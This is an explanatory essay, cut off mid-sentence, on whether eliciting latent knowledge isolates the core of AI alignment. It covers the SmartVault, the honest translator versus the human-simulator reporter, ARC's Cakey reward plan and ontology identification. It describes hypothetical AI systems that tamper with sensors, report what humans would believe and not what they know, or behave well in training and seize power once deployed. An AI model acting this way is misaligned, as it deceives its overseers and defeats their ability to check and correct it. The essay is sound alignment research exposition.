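# Whether eliciting latent knowledge isolates or concentrates the core difficulty of AI alignment

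## What the eliciting latent knowledge problem is and what is in dispute

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot check. It is a research problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) posed the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit that works on alignment theory. Other researchers had discussed closely related problems for about ten years. Christiano, Cotra and Xu claimed to add a more precise discussion of the problem, the possible approaches to it, and why it looks hard.

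When ARC announced the work, it called the problem "central to alignment" and described its core as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. People dispute whether the problem is that central. If it is, then alignment, a sprawling and partly philosophical problem, has a compact technical core that people can work on with pen and paper. Otherwise, ARC may have given alignment a new name or picked out the wrong piece of it.

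### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues work from one toy case, a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that the owner cannot operate it, so an AI system does.

The system is built around a trained model called the predictor. It takes in what the camera has shown so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. People rate some of these predicted videos, marking a diamond on its pedestal as good and an empty pedestal as bad, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. A search procedure then runs through many action sequences, and the vault executes one whose predicted video rates highly. Nobody has to understand the actions, however intricate they are, because the owner judges them by the video alone.

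Selecting for ratings is also the search's weak point. A sequence that stops the thief ends in a video of a diamond and rates well, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake or feeds the camera a false picture. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a lay account by the blogger Scott Alexander, the thief tapes a photograph of the diamond to the lens. More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want safety to depend on an arms race between the owner's sensors and the owner's own AI.

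The predictor, though, has to forecast the video accurately. If it forecasts a diamond on screen because a thief will have taped up a photograph, its internal calculation must account for the taping, or the forecast would be right only by luck. In this sense the predictor "knows" about the tampering. The knowledge is latent because the predictor outputs only a video, which does not show the tampering.

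So ARC adds a reporter, a second output head on the same network. It reads the internal state from which the predictor produces its video, and it answers questions in human language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. If the reporter answered honestly, the owner could reject every plan that involves tampering without understanding how the tampering works.

Christiano's *My research methodology* used an earlier version of this story, with cameras, predicted videos, human ratings and a plan that fakes a convincing result, to show how training on human feedback can fail. The SmartVault version adds the reporter and the problem of how to train it. People cannot reliably answer questions about the episodes that matter most, so the obvious approach is to start with episodes they can understand. A weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot.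 People answer questions about those episodes and the reporter trains on their answers, in the hope that it will also be honest about episodes people cannot follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

To see how that hope could fail, suppose the predictor works as a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as the diamond's location or the voltage on a wire, and each arrow shows that one variable depends on another, with probabilities attached. The predictor fixes the nodes for the first part of the video and the actions, calculates the probabilities of all the other nodes from these, and reads off the second part of the video. Suppose the person who labels the data also has a Bayes net in their head, but with different nodes. The labeller sees both parts of the video and the actions, infers what probably happened, and uses the relevant nodes to answer the question.

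ARC wants the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts the predictor's nodes, after inference, into settings of the human's nodes. For example, the human might have a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's bag", while the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there. The translator searches those points for the diamond and sets the human's node to match. If the predictor's state has the diamond in the robber's bag, the reporter will answer that it is there, whatever the screen shows.

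The human simulator discards nearly all of this. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, runs the human's inference on them, and answers as the human would. If the video would convince a person that the diamond is safe, the simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

These two reporters give identical answers on episodes that people can label correctly. The simulator reproduces the conclusion of a person watching the video, which is true in these episodes. The translator reports what the predictor has inferred, which is also true if the predictor is accurate. The two therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the data don't favor either one. Their answers differ when the video misleads, but the training set has no such episodes because nobody could label them correctly.

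That is the good case, in which the labellers make no mistakes. Suppose instead, as a hypothetical example, that in 50 of 10,000 labelled episodes something on the video fooled the labellers into writing "diamond present" when the diamond was gone.

| Reporter | Matches among the 9,950 correct labels | Matches among the 50 wrong labels | Training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 9,950 | 0 | 0.5% |
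| Human simulator | 9,950 | 50 | 0% |

Training on this data favours the simulator because it copies the mistakes. The mistakes have to be systematic and predictable from the video, since an accidental mislabelling would count against both reporters. Another 10,000 labels of the same quality would not help, because the translator would then fail to match 100 labels.

Better labels would reduce the simulator's advantage over the translator. Christiano and colleagues think that if 10,000 datapoints were enough to train the honest reporter, training could tolerate an error rate significantly below 1 in 10,000. The labellers in the invented example err at fifty times that 1-in-10,000 rate. Christiano and colleagues think very low error rates are achievable, and they assume perfect data for most of their analysis. But perfect data would only make the two models fit equally well, and the result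 would then depend on the training procedure's bias between them. Developers can try to change that bias with a regulariser, a penalty added in training to favour one kind of model over another. In the invented example, the penalty would have to add more to the simulator's loss than the 50 errors add to the translator's. With perfect data, penalising the simulator even slightly more than the translator would be enough.

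These terms are still in use, now for language models. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, restate the translator and the simulator and argue that the gap between what a model represents and what it outputs is now an empirical matter. They cite findings that models can estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that signals inside a network can predict whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. These findings support ELK's premise that a model can have knowledge its output doesn't show. They are much weaker evidence about which reporter training would produce on questions that nobody can answer, because researchers need known answers to score such tests.

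### The builder and breaker game

ARC does its research as a game between a builder, who proposes training strategies, and a breaker, who looks for ways they could fail. The argument that the two reporters tie was one round of this game. The builder proposed training on easy episodes. The breaker replied with a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. In this world, the predictor and the human use different Bayes nets. The builder said that training there should produce the direct translator, and the breaker described a bad reporter it could produce instead, the human simulator.

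The builder may then contest the scenario by demanding more detail and trying to show that it contradicts itself or that training would find the good reporter. If the builder succeeds, the breaker must find another case; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy. ARC hopes the game will end either with a strategy that appears to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of and undermines the intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

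The breaker cannot win with just any odd answer. A counterexample has to meet three conditions:

- The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question that clarifies what the words mean.
- The answer is unambiguously wrong. Usually this means that the question concerns something concrete and that the situation is a central case of it. A thief who snatches the diamond and leaves a fake is a central case of robbery; a thief who replaces its carbon atoms one at a time over many years is not.
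- The model knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the observable consequences of an event while it denies that the event occurred.

A SmartVault meets all three conditions if it predicts that the camera will show a diamond because it will have put a fake one there, and its reporter then outputs the answer that the diamond never left.

The conditions restrict the game to narrow elicitation, which means getting right answers only to questions that people already understand and that have an unambiguous answer. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, someone swaps a chair for a lookalike at 7:05, and a reporter fails if it says the same chair has been there all along. But a reporter does not have to teach overseers about viruses if they believe that miasma causes flu, and a wrong answer about miasma would make a poor counterexample because the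 concept is too vague to determine the right answer. Christiano and colleagues do not formally define "knows". They leave the matter to human judgement because existing strategies fail in cases where nobody seriously doubts what the model knew.

The builder must also meet a worst-case standard: a strategy fails if any plausible way the model might work internally would defeat it. ARC agrees that real networks are messier than Bayes nets, but the breaker has to show only that a predictor could work like one, not that this is likely.

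The word "plausible" excludes some failure stories. In *My research methodology*, Christiano tells a story about an AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms, then notices that this is impossible because the computer would be part of what it had to simulate. He changes the story so that the AI's model is merely alien to humans, which he thinks could happen. He compares his method to theoretical computer science, where people also design algorithms for the worst case, but acknowledges that a theorist can completely specify a graph that causes trouble, while nobody can completely specify a story about the world. Early cryptography is a closer precedent, because researchers told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret before they had exact definitions of security.

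The other requirement is that a strategy be competitive, meaning that it needs only slightly more computation than training the same model with no safety measure. The finished model should also run about as fast as the unsafe one and do its original job about as well. Without this requirement, the builder could win easily, for example by letting people spend as long as it takes to learn everything the predictor knows and then label the hard episodes themselves. ARC worries that someone else would deploy the unsafe version in the meantime.

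### What is in dispute

ARC's larger claim has the form of a reduction, an argument that a solution to one problem would yield a solution to another. Arithmetic has a simple case. Multiplication reduces to squaring, because

ab = ((a + b)² − a² − b²) / 2

so anyone who can square, add, subtract and halve can also multiply: 7 × 5 is (144 − 49 − 25) / 2, which is 35. Squaring therefore carries all the difficulty of multiplication. If squaring were trivial, multiplying would be nearly so. And yet the reduction is worth having. A full table of products for whole numbers up to 1,000 has a million entries, while a table of squares that does the same job has 2,000.

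Christiano and colleagues think that a worst-case solution to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), combined with several other unfinished ideas, may be enough to build a reward signal that people would be happy for a powerful AI to maximise. If alignment does reduce to ELK in this way, ELK is at least as hard as whatever part of alignment the other ideas leave unsolved. The complaint that ELK contains the whole difficulty is therefore close to ARC's own position, and does not refute it. Christiano and colleagues call ELK "much narrower" than alignment and, in the same passage, a good candidate for a subproblem that hides all of alignment's "real meat".

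Three questions are worth keeping separate. Would a solution to ELK suffice for alignment, and if not, what else would be needed? Does recasting alignment as ELK remove any of the original difficulty, or does it only change some of the vocabulary? And is ELK easier to work on, in the sense that researchers can tell sooner when they are wrong? The table of squares shows that a reformulated problem can suffice for solving the original, keep all of its essential difficulty, and still be the better one to work on. A problem can also be pleasant to work on even if solving it would accomplish very little on its own.

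ELK could both isolate and concentrate the core difficulty of alignment. It isolates the difficulty if it keeps the part of alignment that must be solved now and leaves out parts that can wait. It concentrates the difficulty if that urgent part is as hard in ELK as it is in alignment as a whole.

A less favourable verdict is that ELK *relocates* the difficulty, meaning that it looks tractable only because the hard part has moved elsewhere, perhaps into the unfinished ideas that the reduction relies on or into the judgement about what a model really knows. Another is that ELK *omits* the difficulty, meaning that some hard part of alignment never appears in it, so even a perfect reporter would leave that part unsolved.

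People defend four positions on this. ARC holds that ELK isolates much of what is hard in alignment, in a form that theoretical work can make progress on. Some disagree, holding that telling the direct translator from the human simulator is still the original problem, with nothing important removed. Nate Soares thinks the neglected hard part is a different problem, which he calls the sharp left turn, when a system's capabilities start to generalise very widely and its alignment does not keep up. Others hold that the worst-case standard creates much of the difficulty, and that ELK may be manageable for the models developers actually train.

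## The case that the problem isolates what is hard in alignment

ARC's claim that ELK is narrower than alignment rests on a list of things its researchers decided not to work on. Christiano and colleagues name seven matters that occupy other people in alignment theory:

- the complexity or incoherence of human values
- the incentives of powerful optimisers, meaning systems that search hard for whatever scores best
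- the meaning of "agency" and of "corrigibility", which is roughly an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off
- milder forms of optimisation, and Goodharting, in which a measure stops tracking what people care about once a system optimises for it
- the design of a philosophically competent reasoner
- the right account of counterfactuals (what would have happened if things had gone otherwise) and of decision theory
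- the definition of "honesty", and of what it means to "understand" what a model is doing

They postpone these problems without calling them unimportant, and they expect some to come up again on the way to a solution. They wait because it is hard to solve a problem, or even to say what a solution should provide, before a concrete situation calls for one. For example, if the predictor represents the diamond as being in the thief's bag and the reporter answers that it is on the pedestal, the reporter has failed on any definition of honesty, so the builder and the breaker can continue without choosing one. *Consider trying the ELK contest*, a post urging people to enter a competition for ELK proposals, recommends the problem to newcomers for a similar reason. A contestant has to make only one move and one counter-move, which is much less daunting than an open research problem.

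A narrow problem can still be irrelevant, though. ELK isolates the difficulty only if people can't align powerful AI without solving it and the problems that remain afterward are manageable.

ARC considers whether people could do without a solution to ELK by looking at what optimists expect. Some expect ELK to be easy even for arbitrarily intelligent AIs, perhaps because training on easy questions will generalise. Others expect trouble only with superintelligent systems. They hope to get by with weaker ones, which people can oversee by breaking tasks into pieces they understand, and which could then help to solve the rest. Nobody Christiano and colleagues had spoken to thought both that ELK would be a real problem in practice and that people could leave it unsolved for good. In their example, leaving it unsolved would mean watching AIs build a factory in Tanzania and trusting them without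 being able to tell whether it makes nanodrones that will kill everyone.

Getting by with weaker systems would also work only for a time. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* makes the general point that a plan which avoids superintelligent agents must either stop people from ever building them or eventually find a way to handle them. So it is hard to see how people could do without ELK in the long run. Most of ARC's argument is about the separate question of how much else they would need.

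### From cakes to a reward signal

Christiano and colleagues use a deliberately silly example. Suppose that baking delicious cakes turned out to be the most efficient way to train extremely intelligent AI. Developers have a system called Cakey bake over and over, and they score each cake from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is smart enough, it launches a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time. ARC wants the skills and knowledge that Cakey would have picked up, without ever training a system to maximise cake scores. The plan has four steps, and it is meant to work for any reward that depends on consequences, with cakes as the stand-in:

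1. Search for instructions that would let an amplified human, meaning a person with a large amount of AI assistance, bake cakes as delicious as Cakey's would have been.
2. Use ELK to make those instructions intelligible. The most helpful instruction may be to run some physics simulation, which is no use to someone who wants to know whether the people in it are alive. ELK would supply the mapping from the simulation's variables to concepts like "people" and "alive".
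3. Have the amplified human, who now has both the world model and the mapping, score predicted futures. The rule would be something like: keep humans safe, keep options open, and leave it to future humans to decide what to do with the world.
4. Distil the scores into a reward model, and use it to train a new system, Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey.

The search for instructions uses imitative generalization, the proposal to look for the change to human understanding that best lets people predict the data themselves. It assumes that whatever Cakey learned has a form that a person with assistants can use, and that the search can find it with about the same resources as training Cakey would have taken. Nobody has shown either assumption to be true. Christiano and colleagues call imitative generalization more speculative than amplification, and concede that there may be no viable way to safely train the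 assistants for amplification.

Elsewhere in their analysis, they assume that both techniques work as well as anyone could hope and show that ELK would still be unsolved. The optimistic assumption only strengthens that negative result. But the conclusion of the Cakey plan depends on the techniques working, so making the same assumption there weakens the argument.

The argument for placing the difficulty in the ELK step is better. Christiano and colleagues write that Christiano first had a more ominous worry, that training would produce a competent agent with its own goals. One response was to learn what the agent knows instead of training the agent. But suppose the agent cares about something simple in its own model, such as a pattern in its observations. People who adopted the model could predict those observations as well as the agent does but still couldn't tell whether a plan was dangerous,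 because the model might have no variable for a person or a diamond. So the search for instructions could succeed and still leave people with a world model that makes good predictions but that they can't interpret.

This shows that ELK is a real obstacle in the plan. ARC's further claim that ELK contains much of the plan's difficulty is a judgement it made after exploring many of the more obvious hard cases for the other steps. ARC is also unsure where the difficulty lies within ELK. Nearly all of its analysis concerns ontology identification, which might be 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. The other known difficulty is learned optimisers.

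A later, simpler explanation appears in *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, a question-and-answer thread on LessWrong. According to an answer from ARC's side, the hope is to train AI systems on how much people like the actions the systems propose. If the overseers know everything the model knows, this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers already use. If the model knows more, ELK gives the overseers the missing facts. This version doesn't require a search for instructions, so the case for ELK does not depend entirely on imitative generalization.

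According to another contributor to the thread, more ambitious versions of ELK do more of the work of getting good human feedback, so the procedure around them can be simpler. ARC chose the least ambitious version, which leaves much of that work to the surrounding procedure.

### Why narrow answers might be enough

ARC thinks narrow elicitation could be enough because securing a good future resembles protecting the diamond. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. Christiano and colleagues argue that while things are going well, it should be obvious that people are alive, healthy and happy. If that is unclear, something has already gone wrong, so the reporter never needs to settle borderline questions.

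One proposed test looks at the causal history behind an observation. Suppose a predicted future shows humans who look safe. The ordinary explanation is that the AI met their needs, they went on with their lives, and working sensors recorded it. Many other histories would produce the same observation. The data might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointed at a moving picture. The figures it shows might be automata, or actors trained to look happy. They might even be the original people, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons. In each case, somebody did extra work to make things look normal, since a moving picture could have shown almost anything.

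The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary history from any other, but it doesn't have to describe what happened instead. Even "it just happened by chance" would be an acceptable answer about the automata, because it would at least not assure the overseer that everything had gone as usual.

Two cases show which of the reporter's explanations count as wrong. In the first, Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says seven because machines in his brain nudged a neuron. The reporter can acceptably attribute this to randomness, since Alice never had a better explanation of why people pick the numbers they do. In the second, she asks him for the capital of France and he says Paris. Alice does have an explanation for this, which is that Bob learned the answer and is giving it honestly. If someone has hollowed out that part of his brain and a machine is producing the answer, a reporter that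 gives Alice's explanation is unambiguously wrong.

The same approach can avoid some questions that have no clear answer. Suppose an AI could assemble a strawberry from atoms. Instead of relying on the reporter to determine whether the result counts as a strawberry, an overseer can ask for one from a plant that grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to an undisputed strawberry plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. Christiano and colleagues hope to establish the status of future humans in the same way, by tracing them back to people whose status is not in doubt.

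An example in the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a forum post about what a guaranteed solution to ontology identification would imply, challenges the idea that ELK requires only human concepts, not human values. A surgical robot has a plan that would turn a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because its molecules would have the wrong handedness to digest any food on Earth. The owner, who has never heard of molecular handedness, asks only whether the dog will be healthy. Rotating a dog is harmless, and so is mirroring a diamond. To treat mirroring a dog differently, the argument goes, a system would have to know what people value about dogs.

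One reply in the same discussion is that the reporter can answer "ambiguous", and the planner can then look for a plan under which the dog is plainly all right. ARC's causal test also helps, because a dog whose every molecule has been flipped is not healthy for the usual reasons. Both answers work by rejecting strange plans. That is fine if enough ordinary plans would work, which depends on the world and not on how good the reporter is.

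### A utility function made of future selves

A powerful AI would have to weigh more than people's safety. The natural question to ask it is how good the consequences of an action would be. That question is far outside narrow elicitation because answering it can require concepts that people do not have yet, such as those needed to decide whether some alien form of life matters morally. Christiano and colleagues replace that question with one about the next 24 hours.

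Call the person who is deciding today H₀. The AI is considering many possible worlds, and these contain people whom H₀ might trust to decide in their place, usually versions of H₀ tomorrow. In one world the AI locked the door and tomorrow's H₀ ate normally. In another it left the door unlocked and tomorrow's H₀ missed a meal. H₀ finds this out by questioning the AI through ELK, and prefers the first version. The favourite among all the available people becomes H₁, who picks H₂ in the same way:

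Hₙ₊₁ = the person whom Hₙ would most like to hand the decision to

After many rounds, the AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best. Only H₀ exists now, so the AI also has to predict every later choice. Nobody in the chain has to judge the far future until they have grown wise enough to have views about it. Because the real world is uncertain, each person would choose a probability distribution over successors. This raises questions about how to combine many people's judgements, but ARC thinks people can resolve them.

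Christiano and colleagues state four assumptions:

- It is relatively easy to keep humans safe and fairly happy, even while the AI pursues complex plans to gain flexible influence and keep options open.
- People are content for AI systems to do the basics, by present moral views, and otherwise wait for future humans to work out what is good. Doing the basics is also compatible with gathering resources.
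- The AI can reason about what humans want and what future humans will say, at least as well as the reasoning in ARC's own report requires.
- The humans in the chain are basically reasonable and can follow reasoning of that complexity too.

The last two requirements are modest for the kind of AI that ARC is worried about. The AI only needs to foresee that distant humans will be unhappy to find themselves without power, not what they will conclude about ethics. The long chain does not put it at a disadvantage either, because an unaligned rival also has to plan through a long series of its own future copies.

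The first two are about competition, and much more depends on them. Christiano calls them "strategy stealing", the idea that an aligned AI can gain influence for people by any means an unaligned AI would use to gain it for itself. If protecting people takes a lot of resources, the careful AI falls behind, even if its reporter is honest.

Small errors could also build up along the chain. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today shape who will choose tomorrow. This reply is fair as long as nobody is steering the errors.

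### Manipulation that nobody would notice

Narrow elicitation lets the reporter attribute to chance whatever people cannot understand, so it might not reveal that somebody is steering them. A clever plan that works for incomprehensible reasons looks the same as noise. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advert chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants the world full of paperclips. Five years after watching it, the viewer decides to devote their life to making them. The viewer can look back over those years and find nothing wrong, so the chain of delegation would endorse the paperclips.

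ARC's answer is to compare possible worlds. Suppose the viewer could have seen any of 1,000 adverts (the numbers here are invented) and had no preference among them. If 999 of the resulting people would think a paperclip future bad and one would think it good, the AI should follow the view of the 999. The AI can disregard the manipulated view because it is rare, so nobody has to detect or understand the manipulation.

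Good conditions can be rare as well. In another of Christiano and colleagues' cases, most possible mixtures of gases in the air would drive people mad too slowly for an observer to notice. If only one mixture in 1,000 keeps people sane, the same averaging favours the judgement of the mad. The two cases have identical statistics. To separate them, ARC would override the average with the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to, which takes a judgement about which similarities matter. ARC classes this second case with the general challenges of rapid technological change, rather than as an alignment problem as such. That may be reasonable, but it also makes the sufficiency claim easier to defend.

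Another difficulty with averaging over adverts is that the AI must work out what would have happened if other agents had acted differently. The construction therefore relies on counterfactuals, which Christiano and colleagues had put on their list of exclusions. They think it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after narrow ELK was solved. They present the construction as an illustration of why narrow ELK might be enough, and it does show that the idea is not hopeless.

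### What a perfect reporter could miss

Other researchers have asked whether a perfect reporter would always reveal even where the diamond is. *Is ELK enough?*, a write-up of joint work with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Rob Miles, describes a plan in which the vault permanently feeds its sensors the data they would have recorded if it had done nothing. The real diamond then no longer affects anything the predictor has to forecast. A predictor that tracks only what its forecasts require could therefore stop tracking the real diamond and reuse its diamond variable for the simulated one, which never moves. The direct translator faithfully translates that variable and answers that the diamond is in the vault, even if a thief has taken the real one.

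By ARC's rules this is not a failure of ELK, even though the owner has lost the real diamond, because the predictor does not know where it is. A question about sensor tampering would catch the plan, since the predictor can avoid tracking the real diamond only if it knows that the simulation will last. But the same write-up also describes a plan that builds a child AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor can foresee that the child will keep the picture unchanged without foreseeing how, so it may have no variable for tampering either. The owner would then have to ask whether the plan builds such an AI. There may be many more such cases, each requiring somebody to think of a different question.

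The discussion under the post narrowed the claim. A commenter objected that an AI cannot carry out a scheme that depends on facts it does not know. The author replied that the planner, the part that chooses actions, might know them even if the predictor does not. If the planner and predictor share most of one network, the reporter can read what both know, and the author accepted that the examples would then no longer apply. That left a hardness result for ELK without access to the planner, a condition that ARC had not stated. Even access may not always help. A planner that only searches through action sequences by brute force has no hidden knowledge to read, but it could still find a plan that looks good because the predictor stopped tracking the diamond.

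### The claim about deceptive systems

The Cakey plan aims at outer alignment, which means finding a reward signal that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. Inner alignment is the further problem of getting a system that pursues the goal it was trained for. Christiano and colleagues say the plan would not remove the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI, even if people carried it out perfectly. Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey might score well in training only because that serves some other goal, and then seize power once deployed.

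ARC makes a weaker claim about this danger, which is that a worst-case solution to ELK would probably reduce it significantly. This is because a deceptive system and an aligned one can earn the same reward throughout training, just as the human simulator and the direct translator have the same training loss. In both cases, developers need a regulariser that favours the honest candidate. ARC also hopes that imitative generalization could avoid the problem by giving people the knowledge a dangerous agent would have, so that nobody has to train the agent.

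A human simulator resembles a deceptive system, but a solution to one may not work on the other. Because the human simulator has to run a person's inference, the builder can try to penalise that inference, for example by penalising the computation it uses. A deceptive system might not run any such inference and might only need to recognise whether it is still in training. A penalty that removed every human simulator could therefore fail to remove a deceptive system, and developers would have to look for another penalty.

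### If one step fails

ARC's later overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, distinguishes problems that require solving every subproblem from problems where any one solution is enough. The Cakey plan is mostly of the first kind, but its steps would not all fail in the same way.

Without the search for instructions, developers could fall back on the simpler plan of training on human feedback, still using ELK to inform the people who give it. But they would then be training the capable agent directly, which would increase the danger of deception. If the distillation goes wrong, ELK has isolated the difficulty of outer alignment but left much of inner alignment unaddressed.

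ARC's case is most vulnerable at the scoring step. Suppose delegation to future selves cannot work, because manipulation gets through or because keeping people safe takes too many resources. A perfect reporter would still be very valuable, since it would catch fake diamonds and nanodrone factories. But people could not turn its answers into a reward that is safe to maximise. The hard part would then have been the scoring all along, and ELK would have relocated the difficulty rather than isolated it.

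Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, would not attempt the scoring and distillation in this form. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he argues that nobody needs to produce an objective that is safe for a smart agent to optimise directly, and that doing so seems harder than the whole of alignment. He thinks a loss function can train a system to behave well without reflecting what people want. If he is right, the share of the Cakey plan's difficulty that lies in ELK is weak evidence about alignment, because the plan requires solving a harder problem than necessary. He objects to the claim that ELK leads to a complete solution, but ELK could still be useful for telling overseers what a system knows.

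ARC's recent case for its work emphasises mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour rather than ELK. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director describes a programme to find such explanations and use them to detect and address misalignment. The post calls this an ambitious bet that attacks alignment's core difficulties head-on, much the same claim that ARC made for ELK in 2021.

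The elicitation step is still unsolved for current language models. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to stress-test methods for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision. Some of the methods train on easy questions and rely on generalisation to hard ones, as ARC's baseline strategy did. Ensembles of methods and combinations of the two main approaches sometimes did better, but no technique performed reliably across the three challenges.

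## The case that the problem contains the whole difficulty

People who doubt that ARC has narrowed anything can accept its estimate that the elicitation step holds much of the difficulty in its plan. On their view, the step is hard because it keeps the part of alignment that nobody knew how to do. In an older description of alignment, developers want a system to act on a human concept, such as the diamond being safe, but can only reward what correlates with it in training, such as the diamond looking safe. ELK replaces the system that acts with a reporter that answers questions, but developers still have to pick out the diamond's safety, rather than its appearance, inside a model that may have no variable for diamonds.

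Two of ARC's admissions support the doubters. Christiano and colleagues grant that the human simulator is in some sense the correct way to produce the labels, since a human did produce them. They also concede that they have no precise way to specify what the direct translator's functions should do, or even to say why such functions should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's variables and the human's variables both correspond somehow to reality, so the translator should go from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the human's variables. But a training procedure has access to neither correspondence, only to the predictor's internal state and some answers that people wrote down.

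### Three attempts at better labels

The baseline strategy failed because its labels contained only what a person would conclude from the video and the actions, so Christiano and colleagues look for labels that contain more information.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first suggests having a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the episode. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer thinks of three others, finds no sign that anyone exploited them, and concludes that the camera is fine. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

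The breaker replies with a more diligent simulator. A human could think of the operator's trick, and the observer could have followed it if the operator had explained it. A reporter that does the best inference it can in the human's Bayes net, like a person who patiently checks all hundred weaknesses, therefore catches number 9. It misses a trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator is also wrong, so no training example favours the translator. The two reporters give different answers later, when the vault's AI uses something entirely missing from the human's picture of the world. In ARC's example, this is a fact about transistors that lets innocuous-looking conditions corrupt the computer's memory.

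When people don't understand enough, Christiano and colleagues' second strategy is to have AI assistants speed up "doing science", their term for all the ordinary ways in which people improve their picture of the world, from reading books to running experiments. To keep the assistants safe, developers would train them only on tasks that can be broken down repeatedly until a person can judge the smallest ones directly. Debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling are proposals of this kind. If they work, an assisted operator can devise tampering that no unassisted person would have thought of, and label it correctly.

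This time the counterexample is that science may need more computation than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. Gradient descent, which gave the predictor its knowledge, adjusts a network's parameters little by little to reduce its error. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, with a system that can explain why a particular protein folds the way it does. The second could easily take much more computation to train. A competitive solution can do only a limited amount of science, so the bad reporter now runs its inference in the best human-understandable model that can be found within that limit. ARC claims only that this is plausible. A builder could still win the round by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn.

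The third strategy lets people adopt what gradient descent finds. This is imitative generalization, the first step of the Cakey plan. It considers possible changes z to the human's Bayes net, and it learns to forecast the predictions that a person with AI assistants would make after adopting each one. Then it searches for the change with the best score, which one could write as

score(z) = log P(data | a human who has adopted z) + log P(z)

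where P(z) is how probable the human finds the change to begin with. If the search works, the operator now has the best model that the whole budget can find, by any method, and can label cases that defeated the previous bad reporter.

But the best model may have no nodes for diamonds or robbers, the obstacle ELK was meant to remove from the Cakey plan. People could then label only the video. Or the model might keep the familiar nodes but change what they mean, which could be worse because people might not notice.

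Here Christiano and colleagues write that they are effectively "back to square one". A person and their AI assistants are looking at a model that makes great predictions, and they want to know what it implies about the things they care about. ARC doesn't regard this as hopeless. Suppose aliens were simulating our universe and gave us the code, a computer to run it on, and the software that turns it into video. Working out the rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people might locate themselves in it within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. But ARC wants a description of how people would recognise the right match in any model they were given, and it doesn't have one.

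The bad reporter barely changed over these three rounds. It always ran the best available human inference on the predicted video, and only the human model got better. Each improvement let people label more cases correctly but left the question about the remaining cases unanswered. This is good evidence for the doubters, because ARC had assumed along the way that several ambitious alignment proposals would succeed. ARC itself concludes only that these ways of improving the data are not enough by themselves, and that developers will also need a regulariser.

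### An old problem under several names

Christiano and colleagues call the remaining puzzle ontology identification. A model's ontology is the set of things it represents the world as containing, and the task is to find how the human's ontology corresponds to the predictor's. In the classic mismatch, people think in terms of solid objects while the AI represents the world in terms of atoms. ARC finds this picture useful but doubts that it will happen. The AI's concepts could also be higher-level than ours, for example if it made long-range forecasts using alien principles of sociology that don't refer to individuals' beliefs. ARC worries most about messy mismatches, in which the model's variables are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be anything a person would call an abstraction. It notes that people who look inside large language models find some structure they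 recognise and a lot that they don't.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) were interested in the problem long before ELK, as ARC acknowledges. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given a computer too large to physically exist. He chose diamond because what counts as diamond is physically clear. *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained alignment ideas, defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. This goal avoids the complexity of human values, but specifying it is still very hard, because people may not know what carbon ultimately consists of. Even if they do, they may not know how the agent's model represents it.

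The representation problem is almost exactly the same as ELK. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. One of the programs that predict well might contain a model of the world accurate down to the atom. But the designers understand only the program's output, a forecast of the bits that will arrive from a webcam, and they have no general way to use the program's internals to count diamonds. If they reward the agent for pictures of diamonds, it will arrange to see those pictures whether or not the diamonds exist.

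Suppose the designers allow only models that consist of classical atoms, in which anybody could count carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The agent then meets evidence of quantum physics. It cannot represent a world of quarks, so its simplest remaining explanation is a vast computer, built out of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows. It will try to maximise diamond in the universe outside that computer. Arbital points out that an agent would behave identically if it believed in quarks but assigned the same value to every universe that contained them. Let p be the probability of such a universe and c that fixed value. The expected value of an action a is then

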